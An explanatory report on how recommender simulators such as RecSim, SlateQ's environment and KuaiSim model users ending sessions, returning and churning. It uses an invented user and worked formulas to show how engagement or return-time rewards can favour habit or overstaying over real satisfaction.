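# How recommender simulators model users leaving and coming back, and what behaviour that rewards

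## What must a simulator specify about users who leave and come back?

A recommender system is software that picks the few items, such as videos, songs, news stories or products, that a person sees next from a catalogue too large to browse. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick them. A recommender simulator replaces the person with a model that takes in a list of recommendations and produces a response a user might have given. Developers use the simulator to train a policy, or to compare several, before real people use them. In the simplest simulators, the response is a click or no click. More elaborate ones also model when the user stops, how long the user stays away, and whether the user ever comes back. Companies care about these events because they measure an app by how many people open it each day, and at least one, the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, trains its recommender directly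 on how soon people return.

Mei is an invented user with a short-video app on her phone. Whenever the app needs more videos, it sends a request and the recommender returns six. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes a Kuaishou system that uses the same batch size. On Monday at 20:00 Mei opens the app, makes one request, watches one video to the end and closes the app after five minutes. On Tuesday she opens it at 08:10, makes a second request at 08:12, skips nearly everything and leaves. On Wednesday at 21:00 she begins a 55-minute visit in which she makes ten requests and likes and comments throughout, and the log ends with that visit.

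A developer who wants a better policy needs to know what Mei would have done with other videos, but the log holds only her responses to what the old policy showed her. The developer could try the new policy on her, but an untrained policy starts by guessing and improves by showing people things to find out how they respond. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *KuaiSim*, a simulator built on Kuaishou's logs, warn that such a policy can spoil the experience of real users, and that the poor data it gathers can then damage its training. Ie, Hsu and colleagues (2019) name the same risk to users in *RECSIM*, the paper behind Google's simulation platform RecSim. Live trials are also slow when the signal is a return, because each result takes hours or days to arrive.

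A simulator gives immediate results without harming users, but a policy trained in it learns about people only as far as the simulated users resemble them. If the builders assume that better recommendations bring users back sooner, the results of every policy trained there will agree with that assumption. This is why *Autonomous Information Seeking*, a 2026 roadmap for agentic recommender systems, asks whether a simulator matches users' causal responses as well as the distributions in real data. A model can reproduce last month's logs exactly and still be wrong about how people would react to an untried policy.

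### Reinforcement learning in brief

Recommendation policies that account for effects beyond the next click usually come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward in the long run. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) gives the standard definitions, which also apply to recommendation. At each step the program observes a state, takes an action and receives a single number, the reward. Then the state changes and the cycle repeats. For a recommender, each step is one request. The state is the information the system has about Mei at that moment, such as her profile and her last few responses. The action is the list of six videos or, in Kuaishou's case, a set of weights that determines the list. The reward might be minutes watched. In a simulator, the user model supplies both the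 reward and the next state.

The policy should make the total of present and future rewards as large as possible, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away keeps $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, of its value. At $\gamma = 0.5$, it keeps about 0.1%. The choice of $\gamma$ can therefore determine whether tomorrow's visit affects what the policy shows today.

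Waiting for the whole sum before adjusting the policy would take far too long, so many methods also train a second function, the critic. It estimates the total discounted reward still to come from taking action $a$ in state $s$, written $Q(s,a)$. The program corrects each estimate by comparing it with the reward that follows plus the discounted next estimate. Suppose the critic's estimate for Wednesday's first list was 3, Mei's response brought a reward of 1, and the estimate for her second list is 4. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the reward plus the discounted new estimate is $1 + 0.9 \times 4 = 4.6$. The first estimate was too low, so the program moves it part of the way towards 4.6. The policy (the "actor") then shifts towards actions with high estimates.

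A critic is most useful when the reward comes late. A return-time reward depends on the gap until the user's next visit, which nobody knows until that visit begins. The policy is trained to make this gap as short as possible. If Mei received sixty videos on Wednesday and comes back on Thursday, there is no obvious way to divide the credit among them. Cai and colleagues give this difficulty as their reason for using reinforcement learning instead of a model that scores videos one by one or list by list.

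### Session end, return and churn

Mei's log contains three session ends and two returns. Nobody can tell yet whether she has churned, meaning left permanently. People in the field often describe session ends, returns and churn as users "leaving" or "staying", but a simulator needs a separate rule for each.

A session is one visit, from opening the app to closing it. After every request, a simulator must determine whether the visit continues. RecSim can do this with a time budget that the user spends on items, and KuaiSim with a patience counter called temper. *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (2026) uses a modified version of the KuaiSim rule. The metric here is session length, in minutes or requests, which is a poor measure of whether the user liked anything. Ie and colleagues give the example of someone who turns off a music recommendation, perhaps because she disliked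 it or perhaps because someone rang her doorbell.

Return time is the gap between the last request of one session and the first request of the next. Mei's return times are 12 hours 10 minutes and 36 hours 48 minutes. Next-day retention is coarser, since it records only whether she came back the following day, which she did both times. Daily active users (DAU) is coarser still. Kuaishou's *Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025* defines it as the number of unique accounts, excluding spam, that access an app at least once during the day, and reports a 2025 average of 410.2 million. DAU rises if a policy turns a user who comes every second day into one who comes daily, but not if it only shortens a gap from six hours to three within the same day. The same announcement reports that active users spent an average of 126.0 minutes per day in the fourth quarter. That figure totals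 all of a day's sessions, so it doesn't distinguish one long visit from twenty short ones.

Churn can't be observed directly, because a log shows only that a user is absent, not whether they will return. A user who churns is missing from every later count of daily active users (DAU), whereas one who comes back after a week is missing from at most seven. KuaiSim leaves churn out, since every simulated user returns within ten days. A policy trained there therefore cannot learn that some recommendations drive people away for good.

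A longer session need not mean a quicker return. A two-hour binge may well delay the next session, while a serial episode that ends on a cliffhanger can end a session early and bring the viewer back within hours. A policy trained only on session length gets no signal about when users return.

### Two pieces of mathematics

The handiest description of an event that may come now, later or never is its hazard: the chance that it happens at this step, given that it has not happened yet. Let $T$ be the day on which a user returns, with the day after the last visit as day 1. The hazard on day $d$ is

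$$h(d) = P(T = d \mid T \ge d).$$

To return on day 3, Mei must stay away on days 1 and 2 and then come, so $P(T=3) = (1-h(1))(1-h(2))\,h(3)$. If the hazard is the same number $p$ every day, the general formula is the geometric distribution:

$$P(\text{return on day } d) = (1-p)^{d-1}\,p.$$

The mean wait, $m$, is $1/p$ days. One day always passes. With probability $1-p$ the user is still away after that day and, because the hazard has not changed, the expected remaining wait is again $m$. So $m = 1 + (1-p)m$, which gives $m = 1/p$.

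With $p = 0.5$, half of all users return on day 1, a quarter on day 2, and an eighth on day 3. The mean return time is two days, and about one user in a thousand is still away after day 10. Raising $p$ to 0.6 lowers the mean to 1.67 days. Since $p$ is also the chance of a return on day 1, next-day retention and mean return time determine each other in this model, so improving one also improves the other.

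Zhao and colleagues chose the geometric distribution because the return times in their Kuaishou data follow it, with almost no gaps longer than ten days. But a constant hazard is a strong assumption about any one person, because it makes a user who has been away for a week as likely to return tomorrow as one who left last night. The assumption also fails for a group of users with different return probabilities. Suppose half the users have $p = 0.9$ and half have $p = 0.1$. Next-day retention is 0.5, as before. But nine in ten of those who remain away belong to the slow group, so the hazard on day 2 drops to 0.18, and the mean return time is about 5.6 days instead of 2. A geometric user with $p$ above zero also always returns eventually. To allow for churn, a model needs an additional term, such as a probability $c$ that the user never returns, with the remaining $1-c$ spread over the possible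 return days.

Hazards also describe the end of a session, measured per request instead of per day. A user who leaves with probability 0.1 after every request makes ten requests on average. With a time budget or a patience counter, the hazard is zero until the budget or counter runs out, and then it is one.

### Engagement, satisfaction and habit

Mei's log so far records her engagement, meaning her clicks, likes and watch time, but not why she came or what she thought of it. Satisfaction here means her considered judgement that the use was worth it. Habit is a learned tendency to open the app in response to a cue or from past repetition, regardless of how worthwhile she expects the visit to be. Here are her three visits again, with the missing facts filled in.

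| Visit | Why she opened the app | What she did | Her judgement afterwards | Gap before the next visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 20:00 | To find out how to stop a dripping tap | One video, five minutes | Well worth it | 12 h 10 min |
| Tuesday, 08:10 | No reason; she does it at the bus stop | Skipped nearly everything | A waste, if a small one | 36 h 48 min |
| Wednesday, 21:00 | A colleague mentioned two singers' quarrel | 55 minutes, many likes and comments | Wishes she had gone to bed | Unknown |

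Engagement is highest on Wednesday, satisfaction on Monday, and habit accounts for Tuesday.

Papers on recommenders often fail to distinguish the first two. *RecoMind* (2025) has "in-session user satisfaction" in its title, but the reward in its simulator is the predicted score for the user pressing "save". *Beyond Action Imitation* (2026), on a simulator for online advertising, has simulated users grade their satisfaction from 1 to 4, with the rule that a click normally implies at least a 3. Mei's Wednesday would score very well under that rule. Such a variable is best called simulated satisfaction, to distinguish it from a person's own judgement. Similarly, Cai and colleagues write that retention "reflects user satisfaction", though they say a little later that events outside the system disturb it.

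Habit and satisfaction are harder to distinguish, because one can grow out of the other. Psychologists commonly treat a habit as an association between a cue and a response. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* quotes a definition on which the cue comes to trigger the behaviour "without regard to instrumental outcomes", that is, regardless of what the behaviour now brings. The same editorial notes that these associations form through repetition, at a speed that depends partly on reward. So several Mondays of useful videos may have built the bus-stop routine, which can then continue after the useful videos stop. Apps can also supply cues, including notifications, as *Exploring the dynamics of mobile app addiction* notes. Kuaishou credits AI-improved push strategies with a higher open rate, and Yicai's *快手Q3总收入316亿元，日活跃用户达4.17亿* (2026), a news report on the company's third-quarter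 results, describes its retention work as cultivating users' habits of content consumption. Neither statement is about the recommendation policy itself, but both suggest that the company welcomes habit.

Under a return-time reward, Monday's session scores highest in Mei's week because she came back after only 12 hours, and the tap video gets the credit. But she would have opened the app at the bus stop even if Monday's videos had been dull. Over millions of users, such coincidences average out if the policy's recommendations don't affect who develops a bus-stop routine. If they do, averaging doesn't remove the effect, and the policy is rewarded for strengthening the routine just as it is for showing videos that people are glad to have seen. The geometric model represents both as an increase in $p$, so developers who reward early returns can't tell from $p$ whether they are rewarding engagement,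 satisfaction or habit.

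## How does RecSim decide when a session ends?

RecSim, Google's simulation platform, models a single visit and nothing after it. In the environment most relevant to this report, the visit ends when the user's time budget runs out. Good recommendations make the budget fall more slowly, so a policy that recommends well produces longer sessions.

### Three models and a loop

RecSim is a kit for building simulators, called environments. Each environment combines three models. A document model generates the documents, which are the items a recommender can show, such as videos or songs. A user model generates a person with features such as interests or a time budget, and determines how these features change. A choice model determines which document, if any, the person picks from the recommended list, or slate. Whoever builds the environment decides which features the recommender can see.

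In the RecSim paper, Ie and colleagues give the order of events in one step:

1. The simulator reads the user's state and fetches a set of candidate documents.
2. It passes the candidates and the visible part of the user's state to the recommender.
3. The recommender returns a slate.
4. The simulator gives the slate and the user's full state, hidden features included, to the choice model.
5. The choice model produces a response, which may involve chance.
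6. The user model updates the user's state, and the recommender receives the response to learn from.

The loop repeats until the episode, RecSim's term for one run with one user, ends. This happens when the user reaches a terminal state, such as an empty budget, or when the episode reaches a cap on the number of steps. The sample command that Ie and colleagues supply with the code sets this cap at 100. The experimenter's setting ends an episode that reaches the cap, so the episode's length is no evidence about the user. The next episode begins with a newly sampled user.

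Ie and colleagues write that they don't want a "perfect" simulator and don't expect anyone to deploy policies trained in RecSim. They also advise against using the bundled environments as benchmarks, except for researchers who study the phenomena these environments isolate. A rule in RecSim is therefore an assumption for trying out an algorithm, and it would be unfair to fault it for failing to match Mei's log. But people can easily mistake such an assumption for a claim about users, especially when one of its variables is named "satisfaction".

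### The users in the SlateQ environment

Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, introduced both a learning method called SlateQ and the environment in which they tested it. The method deals with the sheer number of possible slates. Ten candidates already allow 120 different slates of three, and a real catalogue allows far too many to try. SlateQ learns a long-term value for each document instead, and computes the value of a slate $A$ as an average over what the user might pick:

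$$Q(s,A) = \sum_{i \in A} P(i \mid s, A)\,\bar{Q}(s,i).$$

Here $P(i \mid s,A)$ is the chance that the user picks document $i$, and $\bar{Q}(s,i)$ is the long-term value if she does. The slate includes an extra "nothing" option.

Each document in the environment belongs to one of 20 topics. Fourteen topics are poor, with mean qualities spread evenly between −3 and 0, and six are good, with means between 0 and 3. The quality of each document varies around its topic's mean. The simulator draws a new user's interest in each topic at random between −1 and 1, regardless of the topic's quality. At each step, the recommender receives ten candidate documents and shows the user three. She picks at most one, and she is more likely to pick a document if its topic interests her more. She learns a document's quality only after picking it, so quality doesn't affect her choice.

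After she has consumed a document, her simulated satisfaction with it is

$$S = (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{interest} + \alpha\cdot\text{quality}.$$

In their experiments, Ie and colleagues set $\alpha = 1$, which they call an extreme value. The interest term vanishes, so $S$ equals the quality of the document and doesn't depend on the user. Two users who watch the same video are then equally "satisfied", even if one loves the topic and the other hates it.

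Consuming a document also changes a user's interest $I$ in its topic. The change has size $0.3\,(1-|I|)\,|I|$ and is upward with probability $(1+I)/2$. (The paper's formula has an extra minus sign, which would make positive interests tend to shrink, but its text says they tend to grow.) Suppose Mei's interest in cookery is 0.5. One cookery video raises it by 0.075 with probability 0.75 and otherwise lowers it by the same amount, for an average gain of about 0.04. If her interest were −0.5, the same video would lower it by about 0.04 on average. A policy can therefore strengthen an existing liking, but showing people what they dislike won't, on average, create one.

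This rule does not depend on quality. A user who likes a low-quality topic will, on average, like it more with every document she watches, however bad the documents are. Her interest grows through repetition, which is closer to habit than to satisfaction.

### The time budget

Every user starts with a budget of 200 units of time, which the recommender can't see. A slate from which she picks nothing costs her 0.5 units. A document lasts 4 units, but watching it reduces the budget by 4 minus a bonus:

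$$b = \frac{0.9}{3.4}\cdot 4 \cdot S \approx 1.06\,S.$$

The session ends when the budget reaches zero. A document of negative quality has a negative bonus, so it uses more of the budget than the time it takes to watch. The general model requires the bonus to be less than the document's length, and the formula meets this requirement up to a quality of about 3.8.

If every document has length $L$ and bonus $b$, and the user picks something from every slate, a budget $B$ pays for

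$$\frac{B}{L-b}\ \text{documents, or}\ \frac{B \cdot L}{L-b}\ \text{units of viewing.}$$

Take $B = 200$, $L = 4$ and $b = 1$. The session holds about 67 documents and 267 units of viewing, a third more than the budget. The extra time comes from a chain of refunds. Watching 200 units' worth returns a quarter of it, 50 units. Watching those returns 12.5 more, then about 3, and the sum of the series is 267. With the bonus formula from the experiments, session length depends on quality as follows:

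| Quality of every document | Bonus | Budget used per document | Documents watched | Units of viewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −3.18 | 7.18 | 28 | 111 |
| 0 | 0 | 4.00 | 50 | 200 |
| 1 | 1.06 | 2.94 | 68 | 272 |
| 2 | 2.12 | 1.88 | 106 | 425 |
| 3 | 3.18 | 0.82 | 243 | 971 |

Each further point of quality adds more to a session than the last. Going from quality 0 to 1 adds 72 units, and going from 2 to 3 adds 546, because each refund lets the user watch more, which brings further refunds. Rewarding a policy for viewing time therefore strongly favours steering users towards the highest-quality topics, if the policy can get them to pick those documents.

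Ie and colleagues attribute the extra time to more satisfying documents, which is sensible for some visits. Someone who sits down for a few songs and finds the playlist excellent may well stay for more. But the same equation also describes overstaying. Suppose Mei meant to stop after 40 minutes on Wednesday, but stayed for 55 and regretted it. For a 40-minute budget to last 55 minutes, each minute of viewing must return about 16 seconds to it. In the SlateQ formula that corresponds to $S \approx 1.03$, a good score in a simulation where most topics score below zero. The model would record high satisfaction for that visit.

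Nothing else in the environment could correct this, because $S$ affects only the budget. It doesn't change what the user picks next, what she thinks of the app or whether she returns. If the builders had named it "absorption" or "difficulty of stopping", their numerical results would be the same. Elsewhere in the same paper they call $S$ the document's "appeal", which is the better name.

Fitting the model to real logs wouldn't settle the question either. A log would show only that Mei's Wednesday session lasted 55 minutes. She could have had a 55-minute budget and no bonus, or a 40-minute budget and a large bonus. Distinguishing the two would require a measure of how long she had intended to stay.

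### What the trained policies did

Ie and colleagues explain that they adopted the budget rule so that a policy that plans ahead could raise overall engagement. A policy with a discount factor of 0, which they call myopic, considers only the current request. Since all documents have the same length, it does best by showing whatever the user is most likely to pick. A policy with a discount factor of 1 also accounts for the extra budget that a good document leaves for later ones. The design makes a gain from planning possible, so the open question was whether SlateQ would achieve it.

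It did, though the gain was modest. The table gives averages over 5,000 simulated users for random slates, a myopic policy and the best version of SlateQ. The viewing and quality figures come from the paper. The last two columns are calculated from the budget formula, assuming that the reported return counts 4 units per document watched and that the reported quality is the average over those documents.

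| Policy | Viewing per session | Average quality | Documents watched | Slates with no pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 159.2 | −0.59 | about 40 | about 32 |
| Myopic | 166.3 | −0.54 | about 42 | about 20 |
| SlateQ, best version | 174.6 | −0.31 | about 44 | about 23 |

The myopic policy beats random slates mostly because users turn down fewer of its slates. Users refuse slightly more slates under SlateQ than under the myopic policy, but they watch better documents, and each session includes about two more of them, or 5% more viewing. The average quality stays negative throughout because the mean over all 20 topics is −0.6 and users keep picking by interest. The average session in these experiments was therefore shorter than the budget. The best policy reduced the penalty for bad documents, but sessions like the 267-unit one above would need much better documents than users watched.

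Viewing time and simulated satisfaction can move in opposite directions even in this model, where one affects the other. In another comparison, Ie and colleagues tested a learner that treats each slate as a single indivisible action against a simple version of SlateQ. This learner reached higher average quality (−0.51 against −0.53) but lower viewing time (164.2 units against 170.7), so a developer who ranks the two by reward would pick SlateQ, the policy with lower simulated satisfaction. They attribute the result to the learner's failure to balance quality with users' interests.

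The SlateQ paper also tests the policies on simulated users who choose documents differently from the users assumed in training. The policies were trained on the assumption that users compare all three documents, but the test users read down the list with fading attention and took the first document that appealed to them. The best version of SlateQ still beat the myopic policy, 167.6 units to 163.6, but its lead was only about half as large as when the assumption held. The paper has no similar test for a wrong assumption about when users leave, so it doesn't show how much of the gain would remain if good documents didn't extend real sessions.

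### Chocolate and kale

A further RecSim environment treats satisfaction as something that builds up slowly. Its documents lie on a scale from "chocolate", which brings high engagement at once and lowers satisfaction over time, to "kale", which does the reverse. The user's satisfaction is a hidden state that drifts with her diet. RecSim's *Developing an Environment* (2019), a tutorial with working code, gives the formulas. Let $k$ be the kaleness of the document just consumed, from 0 to 1, and $n_t$ the user's net exposure to kale so far. Then

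$$n_{t+1} = \beta\, n_t + 2\left(k - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) + \text{noise}, \qquad \text{satisfaction}_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\tau n_t}}.$$

The factor $\beta$, which is below 1, reduces the influence of older documents, and $\tau$ sets how strongly satisfaction responds to $n$. With $\beta = 0.9$ and $\tau = 0.1$, chosen here for illustration, a user who starts at $n = 0$ has satisfaction 0.5. One pure kale document raises it to about 0.52. Ten in a row raise it to 0.66, while ten pure chocolate documents instead lower it to 0.34.

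RecSim then multiplies the average logarithm of engagement by the user's satisfaction. Suppose that average is 5 for chocolate and 4 for kale before the multiplication. At a satisfaction of 0.5, a typical chocolate document brings $e^{2.5} \approx 12$ units of engagement and a typical kale document only 7. But the eleventh chocolate document in a row brings fewer than 6 units, while the eleventh kale document in a row brings almost 14. A policy that chooses documents for their immediate engagement would therefore choose chocolate and end up with less engagement overall.

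Learning this is hard because a single document barely changes satisfaction, while engagement fluctuates widely. Ie and colleagues describe a policy that repeats similar recommendations for several steps so that their combined effect stands out from the noise. In simulation, this policy performed almost as well as one that could observe satisfaction directly.

In the tutorial's code, a user's satisfaction does not affect when the session ends. The budget falls by 1 for each document the user clicks, and the session ends when it reaches 0. The accompanying text confirms that session length is a fixed constant, so a user with a satisfaction of 0.02 consumes as many documents as a user at 0.98. Simulated satisfaction in the chocolate-and-kale environment determines the engagement from each document, whereas in the SlateQ environment it determines how long a session lasts and has no effect on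 that engagement.

The code also differs from its description. In the code, documents with high kaleness lower satisfaction and produce the level of engagement that the description assigns to chocolate. The choice rule hasn't been reversed to match, so users still prefer documents with low kaleness, which now raise their satisfaction. The code therefore removes much of the described conflict between what users click and what serves them in the long run.

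Because the session length is fixed, a policy that keeps count of its recommendations can also identify the last one. The best choice there is chocolate, whatever it does to the user's satisfaction, because kale is worthwhile only for the engagement it adds to later documents. If the user carried her satisfaction into a visit the next day, the last recommendation would affect later engagement too, but the next episode starts with another user.

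### No second visit

An episode in these environments is one session, so the reward for a policy trained in them doesn't depend on whether the user returns. Suppose one policy keeps Mei watching for 267 units and puts her off the app for good, while another keeps her watching for 200 units a day for a week. The second policy gets 1,400 units of viewing over the week, but the simulator ranks it lower because it counts only the first day.

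In Google's announcement of RecSim, Ie and colleagues listed time budget and visit frequency among the features that a developer can give a simulated user. A developer could use visit frequency to generate the user's next visit, but none of the three case studies in the RecSim paper does so.

SlateQ's trial on real people added up engagement over several visits. For three weeks, Ie and colleagues used SlateQ to rank videos on the YouTube homepage for a small share of users. Because homepage visits can be minutes or weeks apart, they discounted rewards by elapsed time. A reward at time $t_2$ is weighted, relative to one at $t_1$, by the factor $\gamma^{(t_2-t_1)/c}$, where $c$ sets the time scale. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $c$ equal to one day, engagement in a visit tomorrow keeps 90% of its value and engagement in a visit next week keeps 48%. The policy therefore gets more reward when a user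 returns sooner, even though no reward was written for return time. The simulated experiments contain no such incentive. The trial found a statistically significant increase in engagement time over YouTube's existing myopic ranking. The paper gives no separate result for how soon or how often people came back, so one can't tell whether the incentive had any effect.

*RecSim NG* (Mladenov, Hsu and colleagues, 2021), a later redesign of the platform, can simulate many users and content providers together and fit its models' parameters to data. A developer could use it to model users returning, but its three published use cases don't. They run for a set number of steps, for example 100 in one and 300 in another, with no time budget and no gap between visits.

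One user model comes close to modelling leaving. A user's satisfaction rises when the best item on the current slate suits her better than the best item on the previous one, and falls when it suits her less. The model then adds satisfaction to the score of every item, while the score for choosing nothing stays at 0. Suppose a slate holds two items that would each score −1 before satisfaction is added. At a satisfaction of 2, each scores 1 and the user picks one of them with a probability of about 84%. At −4, each scores −5 and the probability drops to about 1%. Mladenov and colleagues say that such a user "effectively drops out".

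The simulated user hasn't churned, though, because the simulation keeps showing her slates. Her satisfaction responds to them whether or not she picks anything, so a run of improving slates can win her back. Someone who has quit a real app for good wouldn't see the improvement. The rule also responds to the trend in recommendation quality rather than its level, so a policy could raise simulated satisfaction by starting badly and getting better. A policy that was excellent from the start couldn't raise it this way.

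Chakrabarty and Pal (2025), in *Time-Constrained Recommendations*, also use a time budget, here for online shopping. They start from the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable set of items into a bag of limited capacity. The bag is the shopper's time, each product takes up some number of seconds, and its value is the chance that she clicks on it. Their simulator scores products with a model trained on data from the Chinese retailer Alibaba, but it draws the budgets and the time each product takes from probability distributions that they chose. They describe a product's time as the time spent assessing it before any click, but their formula reduces the budget only when the shopper engages with the product. Looking at a product and rejecting it therefore uses no time, whereas a rejected slate does use time in the SlateQ environment.

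Their budget has no bonus, so nothing the recommender shows can extend a visit beyond the time the shopper started with. The recommender can gain only by using that time better. The results are preliminary. With one learning method, policies that looked ahead fitted noticeably more items into the budget than myopic ones, but the change in clicks was not statistically significant. A comparison between discount factors of 0.2 and 0.8 did show a significant rise in clicks at small and medium budgets.

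Chakrabarty and Pal list as a limitation that budgets don't change with user satisfaction, and they plan to learn time-varying budgets from people's behaviour. A later budget could then depend on how an earlier visit went, but the model would still have no rule for when the later visit takes place.

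## How does KuaiSim decide when a user leaves and when they return?

Unlike the RecSim environments, KuaiSim has a rule for when a user returns. A simulated user leaves when her patience counter, called temper, runs out. The simulator then computes the probability that she returns the next day and draws a return day between 1 and 10. This probability is higher the better she responds to the last list of videos. Zhao and colleagues assumed this relationship when they wrote the formula, so a policy that raises engagement in KuaiSim should raise retention there too.

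### From a list of videos to a reward

KuaiSim learns how people respond to videos from KuaiRand, a public set of Kuaishou logs. While collecting the logs, Kuaishou occasionally replaced one video in a user's list with a random one from a pool of 7,583, so they include some responses to videos that its usual recommendation policy hadn't chosen. Zhao and colleagues report in their supplement that the experiment began with over 200,000 people, of whom KuaiRand keeps the 27,285 who saw at least ten random videos. Kuaishou classes most of them as "full active" or "high active", and nearly all had registered at least two years earlier. After further filtering, KuaiSim's data has 27,077 users, 7,551 videos and 246,738 sessions, with about six logged interactions per session.

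The simulator starts from a real user's profile and history, sampled from these logs. At each request it then does the following:

1. One neural network condenses the profile and history into a state, which the recommender can't see.
2. A second network combines this state with the recommended videos to give a probability for each possible response to each video. The positive responses are a click, a long view, a like, a comment, a follow and a forward. The negative one is "hate", which marks a video as disliked.
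3. The simulator lowers the probabilities for videos that resemble others in the list, because people want variety.
4. It draws the user's responses at random from these probabilities.

Each positive response counts 1 and each "hate" counts −1. The supplement gives the resulting reward, $r$, a range of −1 to 6, so $r$ must be an average over the videos in a list.

This reward measures engagement and counts a click as much as a follow, although Zhao and colleagues write that it represents the user's satisfaction with the list. It can be positive even when the user explicitly dislikes a video. According to the supplement, about a quarter of the videos that people marked as disliked had also received a long view, which almost always comes with a click. A video with all three signals scores $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$, the same as one that the user clicked and then abandoned.

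Simulated users can also respond far more often than real ones. *AURO* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2023), a paper on another retention method, lists response rates for a sample with the same numbers of users and interactions as KuaiRand's random insertions. *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* reports rates from KuaiSim runs with a modified leave rule. The simulated figures below are for one of its policies with four videos per list, and its other policies have similar rates.

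| Response to a video | Logged sample | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Click | 17.6% | 68% |
| Like | 0.48% | 61% |
| Comment | 0.035% | 64% |
| Follow | 0.026% | 58% |
| "Hate" | 0.114% | 53% |

The response model in these runs doesn't reproduce how rare most responses are. In the log, clicks are almost 700 times as common as follows, but in these runs the two rates are close. The simulated users follow the creators of 58% of the videos and mark 53% as disliked. A trained policy should attract more clicks than random videos do, but it can't plausibly produce both of those rates.

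The same fault may not affect Zhao and colleagues' own results. Their formula would give an average reward of about 3.2 at the rates in these runs, but the rewards in their benchmark are around 0.7. Either their simulated users responded less often or their benchmark reward counted fewer kinds of response.

### When temper runs out

At the start of a session, temper equals the maximum number of requests, for which Zhao and colleagues tried values from 5 to 30. It then falls from request to request, and the session ends when it reaches the leave threshold of 1. The paper gives two incompatible accounts of this fall. In the pseudo-code, the simulator subtracts the reward:

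$$\text{temper} \leftarrow \text{temper} - r.$$

Under this rule, better lists use up a user's temper faster and so end the session sooner. A list that she ignores leaves her temper unchanged. If she dislikes every item in a list, the reward is −1 and her temper increases, so a user who disliked every item she was shown would stay until the simulator reached its limit on requests. In the accompanying text, Zhao and colleagues assume the reverse, that less satisfactory recommendations make users lose temper faster.

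KuaiSim's benchmark agrees with the text. It compares four reinforcement-learning methods by average reward per request and by depth, the number of requests before the user leaves. The last column below shows how long the sessions would be under the pseudo-code, with an illustrative initial temper of 15.

| Method | Average reward | Depth reported | Depth under the pseudo-code |
|---|---|---|---|
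| HAC | 0.6895 | 14.98 | 21 |
| DDPG | 0.6841 | 14.89 | 21 |
| TD3 | 0.6476 | 14.63 | 22 |
| A2C | 0.5950 | 14.02 | 24 |

A2C had the lowest reward, so under the pseudo-code it would have had the longest sessions. But its sessions were the shortest, by far more than the variation between runs, which was at most 0.04 requests. When Zhao and colleagues built the simulator from film ratings instead of KuaiRand, the four methods again ranked in the same order by average reward as by depth. The subtraction in the pseudo-code is therefore probably a mistake in the write-up.

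It isn't clear exactly how the reward affects temper. The supplement adds only that temper decreases at a rate of 1, so the formula has to be checked in the released code. *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* modifies the leave module "to make session length depend on the responses", which suggests that this dependence was weak or absent in the code it started from. The dependence was present but weak in Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, where HAC's average reward is 16% higher than A2C's but its sessions are only 7% longer.

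With the modified rule, patience falls by 1 if at least one video in the list gets a positive response and by 2 if none does. The session ends when patience drops below 1. One click on a list of five therefore has the same effect on patience as five clicks. With five videos per list and clicks as the reward, all six policies in the comparison average 19.9 or 20.0 requests, and the rule allows at most 20. Session length is almost useless for comparing those policies, because nearly every list gets at least one click.

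If the text describes the rule correctly, engagement raises a policy's total reward per session both directly and by prolonging the session, which gives the policy more requests. HAC's total is 21% higher than A2C's because it gets more reward per request and its sessions contain more requests. The time budget in SlateQ's environment has a similar effect, but the extra time there depends on a video's quality, whereas in KuaiSim it depends on the user's responses. Videos that provoke comments would therefore extend a KuaiSim session whether or not the user is glad to have seen them.

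### Drawing the return day

When the user leaves, the simulator computes the probability that she returns the next day:

$$p = b_u + \lambda_1 r + \lambda_2 b.$$

A neural network produces the personal bias $b_u$, which represents how active the user tends to be. The global bias $b$ is the same for all users, and Zhao and colleagues tuned it so that return times match the distribution in the logs. The middle term, the response bias, depends on the reward $r$ from the list the user has just seen. The supplement sets $\lambda_1$ to 0.5 and $\lambda_2$ to 0.75. The simulator then draws the return day from a geometric distribution with probability $p$ and restricts it to between 1 and 10.

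Suppose the personal and global terms add up to 0.25 for Mei. If her last list earned a reward of 0.5, her probability of returning the next day is $0.25 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.5$, which gives a mean wait of two days. With a reward of 0.7, the probability rises to 0.6 and the mean wait falls to 1.67 days.

The parameter $\lambda_1$ represents the causal claim that a user would have come back sooner if the recommender had shown a more engaging list. Zhao and colleagues call this an assumption and don't describe an estimate of the effect's size. KuaiRand's random insertions couldn't easily provide one, because they show how people respond to a single random video, not how a whole visit with different videos would affect the next visit. If $\lambda_1$ were 0, the last list would have no direct effect on return. If it were negative, as might be true of people who stay away after a binge, the same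 training would favour less engaging final lists. KuaiSim's global bias could be retuned in each case to give a similar overall distribution of return times, so matching that distribution doesn't show that $\lambda_1$ is right.

The formula can also produce values below 0 or above 1, which aren't valid probabilities. With $r$ between −1 and 6, the response term alone ranges from −0.5 to 3. Zhao and colleagues don't describe any step that keeps the sum between 0 and 1. One option is to clip the sum, so that values below 0 become 0 and values above 1 become 1. Another is to apply the logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Here is how each option would work if the personal and global terms add up to 0.25.

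| Reward from the last list | Sum in the formula | Probability if clipped | Probability if logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 3.0 | 1.75 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

With clipping, a policy gains nothing by raising the reward from 1.5 to 3, because the user is already certain to return the next day. The logistic version still rewards more engagement, but by smaller and smaller amounts. The average reward of 3.2, calculated above from the modified simulator's response rates, would make the response term 1.6, so with clipping almost every user would return the next day.

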